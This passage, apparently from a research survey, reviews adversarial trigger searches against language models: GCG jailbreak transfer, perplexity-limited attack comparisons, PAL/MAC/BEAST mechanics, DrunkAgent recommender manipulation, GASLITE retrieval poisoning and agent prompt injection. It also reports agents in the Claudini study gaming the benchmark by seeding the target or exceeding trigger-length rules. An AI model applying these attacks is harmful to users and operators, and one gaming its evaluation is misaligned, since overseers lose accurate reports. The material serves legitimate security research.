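Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase in the rate of harmful replies was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained these three models for safety with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two replies is better. Searching for triggers directly on such models did not help much. Three triggers made for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, and triggers did not transfer between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

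Meade and colleagues do not think this contradicts the 2023 results, some of which they reproduced, including transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute the claim that GCG reliably finds triggers that work across models. The 84% for a universal trigger on Llama-2 in the earlier table came from a single trigger, and Meade and colleagues found that results on preference-trained models varied widely between searches. They want researchers to report how many searches they ran.

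Their judge was Llama-Guard, from the same family as the judge that missed 52% of harmful replies in Boreiko and colleagues' test, so it may have missed some successes where the result was zero. But it registered large increases on models without preference optimisation, so its errors are unlikely to account for the whole difference. The searches were also limited to 24 hours. Some had not produced a single harmful reply by then, and Meade and colleagues do not claim that no trigger exists.

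They also tested models that had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. One was a copy they made by training the basic version of Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a trigger, it gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, fewer than Starling's 1.0%. Yet GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps. The copy had learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests but not to resist triggers as the original did. For several fine-tuned models, the triggers also worked on requests and topics not used in the search.

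*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a later paper, reports that triggers can work on other requests and models even when the search used only one request and one model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), triggers found on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less aligned Qwen than triggers found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

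Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found the same kind of asymmetry. They made triggers for 100 AdvBench requests on each of five models with about 7 billion parameters and tried them on the other four. They counted a request as a success if the trigger worked either before or after it. Triggers made as suffixes on other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests for Vicuna and on none for Llama-2. Triggers made on Llama-2 succeeded on 73% of requests for Vicuna and 59% for Mistral, but only 5% for Qwen2.5. Transfer evidently depends heavily on how easy the receiving model is to influence, so a result on Vicuna is weak evidence about Llama-2.

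### Comparing attacks under the same limits

The success rates of jailbreak methods are hard to compare because the methods differ in how odd their text looks and how much computation they need. Boreiko and colleagues therefore defined a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. Every trigger had to stay below a limit on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. They also reported the computation each method used and gave every model the same safety-oriented system prompt.

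Researchers often measure perplexity with a language model, but the result then depends on which one they choose. Boreiko and colleagues instead counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of one trillion tokens. Such pairs are called bigrams, or N-grams with N equal to 2. The probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first token occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. For a window of eight tokens, which has seven pairs, the perplexity is

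$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1, \dots, w_8) = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

If every token followed the previous one with probability 0.01, the perplexity would be 100. The limit was 38,276 in every eight-token window, which Boreiko and colleagues chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. It still excludes nearly all triggers from standard GCG, because they contain pairs of tokens that people almost never write. Computing this perplexity takes only a table lookup, and anyone can see which pairs made a text improbable. However, the counts come mainly from English, and the limit rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones.

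Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attack methods to work within the limit and tested them on ten models with 300 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates for two of the methods, GCG and PRS. PRS is a random search that needs no gradients and starts from a handwritten template.

| Model | GCG, no limit | GCG, with limit | PRS, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 70% | 60% | 95% |
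| Llama-2-7b | 36% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8b | 9% | 8% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 10% | 7% | 96% |
| Average of all ten models | 28% | 24% | 82% |

They conclude that success rates on safety-tuned models are lower than earlier papers had reported. This is true of GCG and the three methods not in the table, which averaged between 10% and 19% under the limit. But PRS succeeded on most requests for nearly every model. GCG did worse on Llama 3 and 3.1 than on Llama-2, while PRS did better, so GCG's low rates on the newer models don't show that those models are hard to jailbreak. Within the limit, GCG had a higher success rate than the average for methods designed to produce readable text.

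### GCG on later models

GCG's results vary even on a single model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a separate trigger for each request, Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 56%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40%, and Boreiko and colleagues 36%. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary GCG as a baseline for a faster version and reported 17% on HarmBench and 21% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. In the same paper, adding random tokens without any search led to replies judged harmful for 8% and 6% of requests, so part of GCG's measured success may not come from the search. The papers used different requests, settings and ways of judging replies, and none of them isolates which of these caused the spread.

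Ciosek and colleagues also tested two generations of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. On Qwen2.5-3B, released in 2024, GCG succeeded on 49% of HarmBench requests and 60% of JailbreakBench requests. On Qwen3-4B, from 2025, it succeeded on 5% and 0%.

Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. The success rate was 4.0% on AdvBench and 12.3% on a set of harmful programming requests. They attribute the drop from their smaller models to size, arguing that larger models are harder to search. But their three models also came from three different developers and differed in training, and the two Qwen models show that success can collapse with hardly any change in size. They also used a small search budget of 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, or 20,000 tests per run, about a thirteenth of the original default.

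Evidence on newer commercial models comes from a related problem, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested agents with tools for tasks such as sending email and making payments. The researchers checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, so they didn't need a judge to score the final result. Across 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks, GCG succeeded 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45% for TAP, a method in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another. Triggers from small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. TAP, which the researchers could run directly on GPT-5, succeeded about 5% of the time.

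GCG thus did better on Qwen3-4B in this test than in Ciosek and colleagues' jailbreak tests. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, and the injected text stated the attacker's instruction in plain words, with the trigger tokens around it. But the agent would normally perform many of the actions, such as sending an email, for its user, so the trigger had to make the model follow the wrong person's instruction but often didn't have to overcome a refusal.

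## 2023 to 2026: how pools of candidate triggers are seeded, scored and resampled

Most trigger searches since 2023 follow GCG's loop. They start from a seed, propose a pool of candidates, score the pool, and choose which candidates to keep for the next round. Researchers have tried several ways of doing each step, and they can often change one without changing the others.

### Choosing a seed

The simplest seeds have no meaning. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, start from 100 exclamation marks to measure how hard the search is when nothing in the input hints at the target output. In their comparison of search methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif run each search three times from different random tokens, since a single run may succeed by luck.

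A seed can also be text that already has some of the wanted effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on the model Gemma-3-12B. They started searches for jailbreak triggers from random tokens and from a handwritten instruction to answer in agreement, then tried the triggers they found on 100 new requests. The handwritten seed more than doubled the median success score, but its results varied much more between runs.

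They also tested the handwritten template used by PRS, the random search that did so well in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. Triggers placed in this template scored highest, above 60%. But when they filled the trigger's place with exclamation marks and did no search, they found that most of this success came from the template. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence for a search method unless the researchers also report how well the seed and the surrounding text work without the search.

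*Claudini* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked AI agents to write better search programs, which had to find a 15-token trigger that made a model output a target string of ten random tokens. One agent noticed that the trigger was longer than the target and put the target into the seed, so the model only had to repeat it. Its program reached a lower loss than any other tested on that model, but the search had not improved, and the researchers left the result out of their main comparison.

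Some methods get their seeds from a language model, which can write fluent text on the right subject. Others use the result of an earlier search. PAL, which targets models the searcher can only query, starts from a trigger already optimised on a surrogate model.

### Proposing changes

GCG computes a new gradient in each round and discards the old one. These gradients can change a lot between rounds, especially when the search switches between requests. MAC, introduced in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024), steadies them with momentum, a technique already used in attacks on image models. It keeps a running mixture of past gradients and uses that instead of the latest gradient to shortlist swaps.

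In one common form of momentum, with a decay factor of 0.6, the new value is 60% of the stored value plus 40% of the latest gradient. Suppose the estimated change in loss for one swap is −1 in each of the first two rounds and +0.5 in the third. Starting from zero, the stored value goes to −0.4, then −0.64, then −0.18. After the third round, the swap still looks slightly helpful, although it would look harmful based on the latest gradient alone. ARCA, by contrast, averages gradients within a single round. When the search is for a universal trigger, MAC carries the stored value from one request to the next.

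A program can also propose swaps at random. Rando and Vaiter's method is about as simple as a trigger search can be:

1. Compute the loss of the seed.
2. Move to the next position in the trigger, going back to the first after the last.
3. Draw five tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and test each one in that position.
4. If the best of the five lowers the loss, keep it. Otherwise, leave the trigger unchanged.
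5. Return to step 2 until 100,000 tests have been used.

For a trigger of 100 tokens, this means 20,000 rounds, or 200 visits to each position. The program draws 1,000 tokens for each position, about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Step 4 prevents the loss from rising, so the search gets stuck once no single swap lowers it. GCG always moves to one of its new candidates, so it may escape.

PRS gets round this problem by changing several adjacent tokens together. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version starts with blocks of four tokens and uses smaller blocks as the search goes on. If 50 rounds pass without improvement, it replaces the whole trigger and starts again.

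Random proposals need no gradients, so they skip the backward pass and work on any model for which the searcher can compute a loss. But most random swaps are useless, and the searcher has to test each one. If the model belongs to someone else, every test is a query that the searcher pays for and that the provider may notice.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of queries to the target model by using a surrogate model's gradients. In each round, PAL computes the gradient on the surrogate and draws 128 candidates, as GCG would. It scores all 128 on the surrogate and sends only the best 32 to the target model. It then uses the target model's loss to choose which of the 32 to build on. PAL can also train the surrogate on the target model's replies to make the two models respond more alike.

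PAL checks candidates against the target model every round, whereas in ordinary transfer the searcher finishes a trigger on a surrogate before trying it on the target. The surrogate's ranking errors therefore waste some of PAL's queries but do not ruin the whole search. The surrogate must still rank candidates roughly as the target model would, or the best ones may be among the 96 that PAL never sends. Sitawarin and colleagues expect suitable surrogates to be easy to find, because many open models share an architecture and training text, and developers train some of them on the outputs of commercial models.

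The same paper introduces RAL, a simpler version of PAL without the surrogate. RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its shortlist is random. Comparing RAL with a gradient method therefore gives some idea of how much the gradient helps.

BEAST builds the trigger from left to right, without a seed, and draws candidate tokens from the target model's own predictions. In the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, this beam search keeps 15 partial triggers, draws 15 possible next tokens for each, scores the resulting 225 candidates and keeps the best 15. A 20-token trigger takes at most 4,500 tests, compared with 256,000 for a full GCG run. The text also tends to be more fluent, since each new token is a plausible continuation under the model's predictions.

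But BEAST can't go back and change a token. If the first three words are a poor start, it can only drop that partial trigger for another, and all 15 partial triggers may share the same weakness. A related method, AdvDecoding, uses the predictions of a separate language model and includes fluency in the score.

### Scoring the pool

If the searcher can see all the output probabilities, each candidate's score is usually the log-likelihood of the target string. PRS scores only the first target token. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried more elaborate formulas on Gemma-3-12B, including ones that use the model's internal activity, and found no consistent improvement. Changing the target string helped more, and the median success score rose by more than half when they replaced the standard agreeing opening with the start of a reply from a version of Gemma that no longer refused.

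Commercial services reveal less. When Sitawarin and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's chat service gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which often excluded the target token. They could work out the missing value with another query, so each target token took up to two queries. At two queries per token, one round with an 18-token target string and a pool of 32 candidates would take 1,152 queries, and a budget of 25,000 would cover only 21 rounds.

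To save computation, some searches stop scoring a candidate trigger as soon as the model's output departs from the target string. If the target string is "Kettle B first" and a candidate makes the model write "Kettle A", the program drops that candidate at the second token without computing the third. This discards little of value if the service uses greedy decoding, because the model would not have produced the target string anyway.

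If a service returns only text, the searcher can count successes in sampled replies, but these counts are noisy, and always choosing the highest one makes the problem worse. Suppose that 20 candidates each put kettle B first in 30% of replies, and the program samples ten replies per candidate. In about 96% of rounds, at least one candidate will succeed five or more times by luck. That candidate would appear to work at least half the time, although all 20 are equally good. Retesting the winner on fresh replies would reveal the mistake. DrunkAgent, described below, avoids the problem by scoring candidates on a surrogate model whose probabilities it can read.

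### Choosing what survives

GCG, MAC, PAL and RAL carry one trigger into the next round. This concentrates all the tests on the most promising string but discards everything else the round found. BEAST keeps a beam of 15 partial triggers but selects again each time it adds a token. QCG keeps a buffer of the 128 best complete triggers found so far. A trigger can stay in the buffer for many rounds, so the search can return to it if the current best stops improving. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's runs, QCG tested 1,024 random single-token changes in each round.

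Survival can also depend partly on chance. A program with $n$ candidates and scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ can select candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

This formula is called the softmax. The table applies it to four candidates whose scores are log-likelihoods of the target string.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood | $e^{s}$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
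| A | −1 | 0.368 | 56% |
| B | −2 | 0.135 | 21% |
| C | −2 | 0.135 | 21% |
| D | −4 | 0.018 | 3% |

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the third column gives the probability of the target string under each candidate. A candidate that makes the target string twice as likely is therefore twice as likely to be kept.

Greedy selection would keep A every time. For example, the candidates might be two-sentence descriptions of a kettle, where A has a persuasive first sentence and a weak second one, and B has the reverse. Joining A's first sentence to B's second might give a log-likelihood of −0.5, better than either original. A greedy search would already have discarded B's second sentence and could only find it again by editing A, with each intermediate edit having to score higher than the alternatives. A program that draws two different candidates using the weights in the table picks A and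 B together about 41% of the time and can try the combination immediately. The drawback is that it sometimes uses tests on D.

Selection becomes less random as the gaps between scores grow. Long target strings usually have lower log-likelihoods, and often larger gaps between candidates. If the scores were −10, −20, −20 and −40, candidate A would have a 99.99% chance of selection, so the softmax would be greedy in practice. Dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, restores the variety. RAF, a promotion method from 2025, controls its random choice of tokens this way.

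Genetic algorithms combine parts of surviving candidates, a step called crossover. Crossover suits readable text better than strings of fragments, because a sentence often keeps its effect when moved to another description, while a token in a GCG trigger may work only beside its original neighbours.

### A pool-based search that promotes products

DrunkAgent is a promotion method that uses a pool at every step. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, designed it to test recommender systems in which a language model plays each user and each product. Every user and product has a memory, a short text that the system revises after simulated interactions. To make a recommendation, the model reads one user's memory and the memories of ten products, then ranks the products. Sellers write the product descriptions, and each description serves as the product's first memory. Yang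 and colleagues assumed that a dishonest seller could change only this description.

The seller can't see inside the recommender, so the search runs on a surrogate, the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one example, the surrogate plays someone who enjoys CDs and has to sort ten of them. The user has no particular taste, so that the description will not suit only one kind of listener. The competing CDs are popular ones, because a description that outranks them should also outrank less popular CDs. The target string is the start of a sorted list with the seller's CD in first place. The search then runs as follows:

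1. GPT-4 writes ten descriptions of the product.
2. The surrogate scores each one by the log-likelihood of the target string.
3. The five best descriptions go into the next round unchanged.
4. The program also draws five descriptions from the pool, using softmax weights.
5. It cuts these five at random points and exchanges slices of text between pairs.
6. GPT-4 rewrites each result so that it reads well, and can add new wording within a length limit.
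7. The five unchanged and five rewritten descriptions form the new pool, and the program returns to step 2. After 20 rounds, it takes the description with the best score.

The best score in the pool never gets worse, because step 3 keeps the top-scoring candidates. Steps 4 to 6 add variety. Crossover alone would leave broken sentences, which GPT-4 repairs. GPT-4 also adds phrases absent from the original ten descriptions, but using it largely limits the search to text that GPT-4 would write.

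A DrunkAgent run scores only about 200 descriptions, but each round changes whole phrases. Yang and colleagues say that DrunkAgent needs 20 queries, while the methods they compare it with needed between 23 and 100. However, 20 is the number of rounds, and each round scores up to ten descriptions. These queries go to the surrogate, so the recommender's operator would not see them.

A second part of DrunkAgent, separate from this search, adds text intended to stop the recommender from revising the product's memory, so that the seller's description stays in place.

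Yang and colleagues tested the finished descriptions on three recommenders that use GPT-3.5-turbo. One uses only the current memories, another also retrieves older parts of the user's memory, and the last adds the user's past purchases. They compared DrunkAgent with six simpler methods, which insert typing errors or punctuation, replace words, add praise, or have a chatbot rewrite the text. The table gives the percentage of users for whom the promoted product came first.

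| Recommender | Products | Original description | Best simpler method | DrunkAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current memories | CDs | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| Current memories | Office products | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| Current memories | Musical instruments | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| With retrieval | CDs | 5% | 6% | 31% |
| With retrieval | Office products | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| With retrieval | Musical instruments | 2% | 2% | 13% |
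| With past purchases | CDs | 4% | 16% | 49% |
| With past purchases | Office products | 3% | 12% | 14% |
| With past purchases | Musical instruments | 1% | 5% | 14% |

DrunkAgent did best in all nine tests, but some of the margins are small. Each test had only about 100 users, so the difference between 12% and 14% for office products is two people. If ten products were sorted at random, each would come first for 10% of users. With their original descriptions, the promoted products came first less often than that, perhaps because the descriptions contained little more than a title and category, or because the prompts listed the promoted product last.

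The promoted product also tended to rank either first or below third. For musical instruments on the basic recommender, it ranked first for 23% of users and in the top three for 24%. A random order would put it in the top three for 30% of users, and DrunkAgent exceeded that only for CDs.

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on the basic recommender. Without the search, the product came first for 8% of users in CDs, 13% in office products and 15% in musical instruments, so the search made a large difference for CDs and a smaller one elsewhere. With the search but without the text that protects the memory, the figures fell to 7%, 6% and 3%. These were close to the figures for the original descriptions, so an optimised description evidently helped little once the recommender had revised it.

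The descriptions had lower perplexity than those from the simpler methods. Paraphrasing them with another language model did not stop the promotion and made it slightly more effective for office products.

### Fourteen methods with equal computing

Papers that introduce a search method usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they test on different models and with different amounts of compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 methods under the same conditions on four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. On each model, every method used the same loss to search for a 20-token trigger for each of 15 harmful requests, with three random starts per request.

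Each run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run used. Counting operations is fairer than measuring time, because time depends on how well the program is written. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG took about 60 minutes for 500 rounds, while a popular version of the same algorithm took 149 minutes and ended with a similar loss.

They ranked the methods from 1 to 14 on each run by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks. If all the methods were equally good, each would average 7.5. The leaders were:

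| Method | How it proposes swaps | Candidates per round | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random | 32 | about 5 |

A difference between two methods was statistically significant if their mean ranks were at least 1.48 apart. PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC was not, and RAL was not significantly worse than GCG. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient estimate and never tests its candidates, came last by a clear margin. BEAST and AdvDecoding also ranked low, as did two methods that search points between tokens and then convert the result back to real tokens.

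The searcher had full access to all four models, so Ben-Tov and Sharif let each target model act as its own surrogate. This made PAL a version of GCG with different settings, and its lead therefore does not show that surrogates help. PAL tests a quarter as many candidates per round, so the same amount of computing allows several times as many rounds, which may be why it did better.

MAC's result is ambiguous in a similar way, because MAC both adds momentum and uses half as many candidates as GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif also built a method that combines PAL's settings with MAC's momentum, so comparing it with PAL isolates the effect of momentum. The new method's average rank was 3.26 and PAL's was 3.49, a difference too small to be significant.

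More surprisingly, RAL's random proposals did about as well as GCG's gradient shortlists when both had the same amount of compute. RAL computes no gradients and tests only 32 candidates per round, so it can run many more rounds. This helps only when tests are cheap, so someone who pays for each query has more reason to want a good shortlist. RAL also still needs the model's probabilities.

The ranking changed little when the computing budget was cut to a third or a tenth. At a thirtieth, it agreed only moderately with the full-budget ranking, and the beam searches moved up because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. Both beam searches finish when the trigger is complete, after less than a tenth of the full budget, so their low ranks at full budget partly reflect computing they could not use.

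A lower loss generally meant more successful jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) between the ranking by loss and the ranking by success.

A second comparison tested the same methods on document retrieval, where the trigger helps a passage rank higher in search results. Each method added 30 tokens to a passage to bring its embedding closer to the average embedding of a set of queries. Across four embedding models, the methods' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their ranking in the jailbreak test. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, though the differences among the three were not significant. Methods that reached a lower loss also got the passage into the top ten for more queries, including queries that the search had not used. Advances in jailbreak research are therefore likely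 to help people raise a document's rank, at least when they have full access to the model.

### Search methods written by AI agents

Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used each method's published settings, and PAL's lead over GCG suggests that settings matter a good deal. *Claudini* tests how much better the existing methods could become. Its researchers gave AI agents, including Claude Code, a library of 33 methods, their results and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computing. An agent read the results, wrote a new method and tested it, repeating this for about 100 rounds.

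The methods had to produce random strings of ten tokens. These strings have no meaning, so a method can't do well by exploiting the subject of the text, as it might with an opening that agrees to a request. For comparison, Optuna, a program that tunes settings automatically, ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best existing methods.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best existing method had a loss of 4.02 on new target strings with its original settings and 2.45 after tuning. The best method written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and one by Kimi K2.6 reached 0.24. The agents developed their methods only on random target strings, but the methods also worked on tasks with meaningful ones and on models the agents had not used. This fits with the similar rankings for jailbreaks and document retrieval, where methods that were good at lowering one loss were also good at lowering the other.

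The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings, and they depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the strings used for development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random after a number of rounds without improvement, or first returning to the best state found so far and then replacing tokens.

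Claude's best method was based on ADC, a published method that mixes many tokens at each position and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. Two older searches of this kind ranked low in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but it did not include ADC, so those results do not rule out the whole approach.

The researchers also saw agents exploit the test. In another run, once real improvements became scarce, Claude made the trigger longer than the rules allowed and tried many random starts until one gave a low loss. The reported loss fell sharply, but performance on new inputs did not improve. *Claudini* recommends comparing any new method with existing methods that have been tuned as much, since an untuned method is easy to beat.

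## 2023 to 2024: the same search used to raise a rank or a score

In the year after GCG appeared, researchers applied trigger search to retrieval, recommendations and marking. A shopping assistant built on a language model can't read a whole catalogue for every request, so a program called a retriever first picks out a few passages that look relevant, and the model reads only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A seller's text has to be retrieved before it can influence the model's recommendation. Language models also mark texts, including exam answers and the output of other models.

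### Getting a passage retrieved

Search engines that compare embeddings are known as dense retrievers. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for new passages that a retriever would return for as many queries as possible. They added these to the collection of texts, or corpus, and left the retriever alone. Given a set $Q$ of sample queries, the search looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity:

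$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a)$$

Here $E_q$ and $E_p$ compute the embeddings of queries and passages, and the dot is a dot product, as in HotFlip's estimate. There is no target string because a retriever doesn't generate text. The loss is the negative of the average similarity.

Suppose two queries about kettles have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a passage has the embedding (1, 1). The similarities are 1 and 1.4, which average 1.2. The average of the two query embeddings is (0.8, 0.4), and its similarity to the passage is also 1.2. The two values are always equal when similarity is a dot product, so a program can average the query embeddings once and search for a passage with high similarity to that average, however many queries there are.

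A passage embedding at (2, 2) points in the same direction as one at (1, 1) but is twice as long, and its average similarity to the queries is 2.4. A search can therefore raise the average by lengthening the embedding, without bringing the passage closer to the queries in meaning. Some retrievers use cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths, so lengthening the embedding doesn't help.

Zhong and colleagues started from a random passage and cut or padded it to 50 tokens. In each of 5,000 rounds, their program picked one position at random, used HotFlip's estimate to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, calculated their exact scores on a batch of 64 queries and kept the best. To make several passages, they sorted the sample queries into groups with similar embeddings and ran a separate search for each group. The table shows the percentage of new questions about Wikipedia for which at least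 one of the added passages ranked in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Contriever learned from unlabelled text, while the other four retrievers also trained on queries paired with relevant passages. Adding 500 passages to the corpus of 2.7 million gave a success rate of at least 50% on every retriever.

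The 50 passages made for Contriever also worked on other subjects, reaching the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance and 76% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. But they hardly worked on other retrievers. Success was below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-ms, and zero between different families of retrievers. The passages also failed completely against BM25, an older method that matches keywords. When Zhong and colleagues searched against BM25 directly, the search produced passages that repeated a single common word, and none of these reached the top 20.

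Most of these passages were gibberish, which would be of little use to a seller. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation and optimising only the rest. One such passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% when the search could change every token. With ten passages, the figures were 59.6% and 98.1%.

### Carrying a message into the results

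*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assumed access to a complete training set of queries. A seller is more likely to know the subject that customers will ask about than their exact words. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built a search for this situation, called GASLITE. Each passage begins with a fixed message, and the search optimises a trigger placed after it. The searcher has white-box access to the retriever but can't read the corpus. With the published settings, the search goes as follows:

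1. Average the embeddings of the sample queries.
2. Fill the trigger with 100 tokens of arbitrary text.
3. Make 50 copies of the trigger, each with one token changed at random, and average the gradients computed on them.
4. Pick 20 positions at random. At each one in turn, shortlist 128 tokens, test them exactly and keep the best, or keep the old token if none is better.
5. Return to step 3 until 100 rounds are complete.

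Step 3 averages gradients, an idea from ARCA. A full run makes up to 256,000 exact tests, the same maximum as GCG, but it can accept up to 2,000 swaps, compared with GCG's 500.

GASLITE also discards candidates whose tokens would change if the text were tokenized again. A search might put the tokens "ket" and "tle" next to each other, but a retriever processing the finished web page could read "kettle" as one token and compute a different embedding. The method of Zhong and colleagues does not check for this, which Ben-Tov and Sharif give as the main reason it did poorly in their tests. Removing any one of GASLITE's three changes (several swaps per round, averaged gradients and the token check) lowered its success by 5 to 16%.

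*GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested nine retrievers on a corpus of 8.8 million passages. The easiest task was to promote a message for one query known in advance. The message alone never reached the top ten. Copying the query into the passage, an old trick in search-engine optimisation, put it in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. With GASLITE's trigger, the passage ranked first for every query tested on all nine retrievers.

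For the more realistic task, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, and used half of the queries about each one in the search. They added ten passages and tested them on the other half. On six of the nine retrievers, at least one added passage ranked in the top ten for more than half of the new queries on average. Copying sample queries into the passages no longer helped much, except on Contriever. In a test with a single passage, GASLITE also reached a higher similarity than GCG and ARCA in less time.

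Promoting a message for queries on any subject was much harder. Even with 100 passages, the success rate on most retrievers was between 5% and 20%. Varied queries are spread widely through the embedding space, so a passage near their average may not be especially near any of them.

To find out how much of the failure came from weak search, Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested artificial embeddings placed exactly at the average of each group of queries. These embeddings did not come from real text, so they show what a perfect search for this objective would achieve. With ten passages per subject, GASLITE did nearly as well on every retriever, so a better search would have gained little there without more passages or a different objective.

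In one experiment explicitly about selling a product, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added passages to the corpus that promoted its competitors, including direct answers to likely questions. They used half of 150 generated phone-buyer questions for the search and the other half for the test. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which each brand appeared in the top ten.

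| Brand | Before | With ten plain advertisements | With ten optimised advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented brand | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.2 |
| iPhone | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Galaxy | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Pixel | 68.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| OnePlus | 16.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The advertisement was a joke that praised the phone for deleting its owner's photos. The phone became about as visible as the iPhone, which appeared in more than 100,000 passages. The other brands lost little because the results have ten places and a newcomer takes only some of them.

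Retrieving a passage doesn't guarantee that the language model will repeat its message. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages hostile to Harry Potter into the novels and loaded the altered text into OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses RAG. They reused passages from the earlier experiment and ran no new search. For 65% of 20 questions about the character, the three passages the application retrieved included at least one hostile one, compared with 5% when they inserted only the message. But the language model gave a negative answer to only 35% of the questions.

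Both teams tested simple defences. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could separate their passages from ordinary ones almost perfectly because the text was so improbable. Ben-Tov and Sharif could get round this kind of filter by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the objective or by shortening the trigger to ten tokens, while keeping most of their success on the retriever they tested.

A limit on the length of embeddings was harder to evade. Zhong and colleagues used one on Contriever to reduce the attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's normal accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. When Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long embeddings in the search, their passages got past a length filter on Contriever-ms but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries. A length filter does not help when the retriever uses cosine similarity, as the one in the phone experiment did.

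A company that sells access to an embedding model returns the embeddings, so an attacker can compute the loss without knowing the model's weights. Zhong and colleagues had thought the lack of transfer would make a retriever with secret weights hard to attack. In their 2026 toolbox paper, Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted PRS, the random search used for jailbreaks, to an embedding model that OpenAI offers only as a service. Using no surrogate model or gradients, they produced ten passages that reached the top ten for most new queries about Harry Potter.

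### Getting recommended first

A product that has been retrieved still has to compete with the others in the language model's input. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, assumed the product had already been retrieved and used GCG on this second step. They gave Llama-2 a prompt containing the names, descriptions, prices and other details of ten fictional coffee machines, along with a customer's request for an affordable one. One product's entry also contained a trigger, which they call a strategic text sequence (STS).

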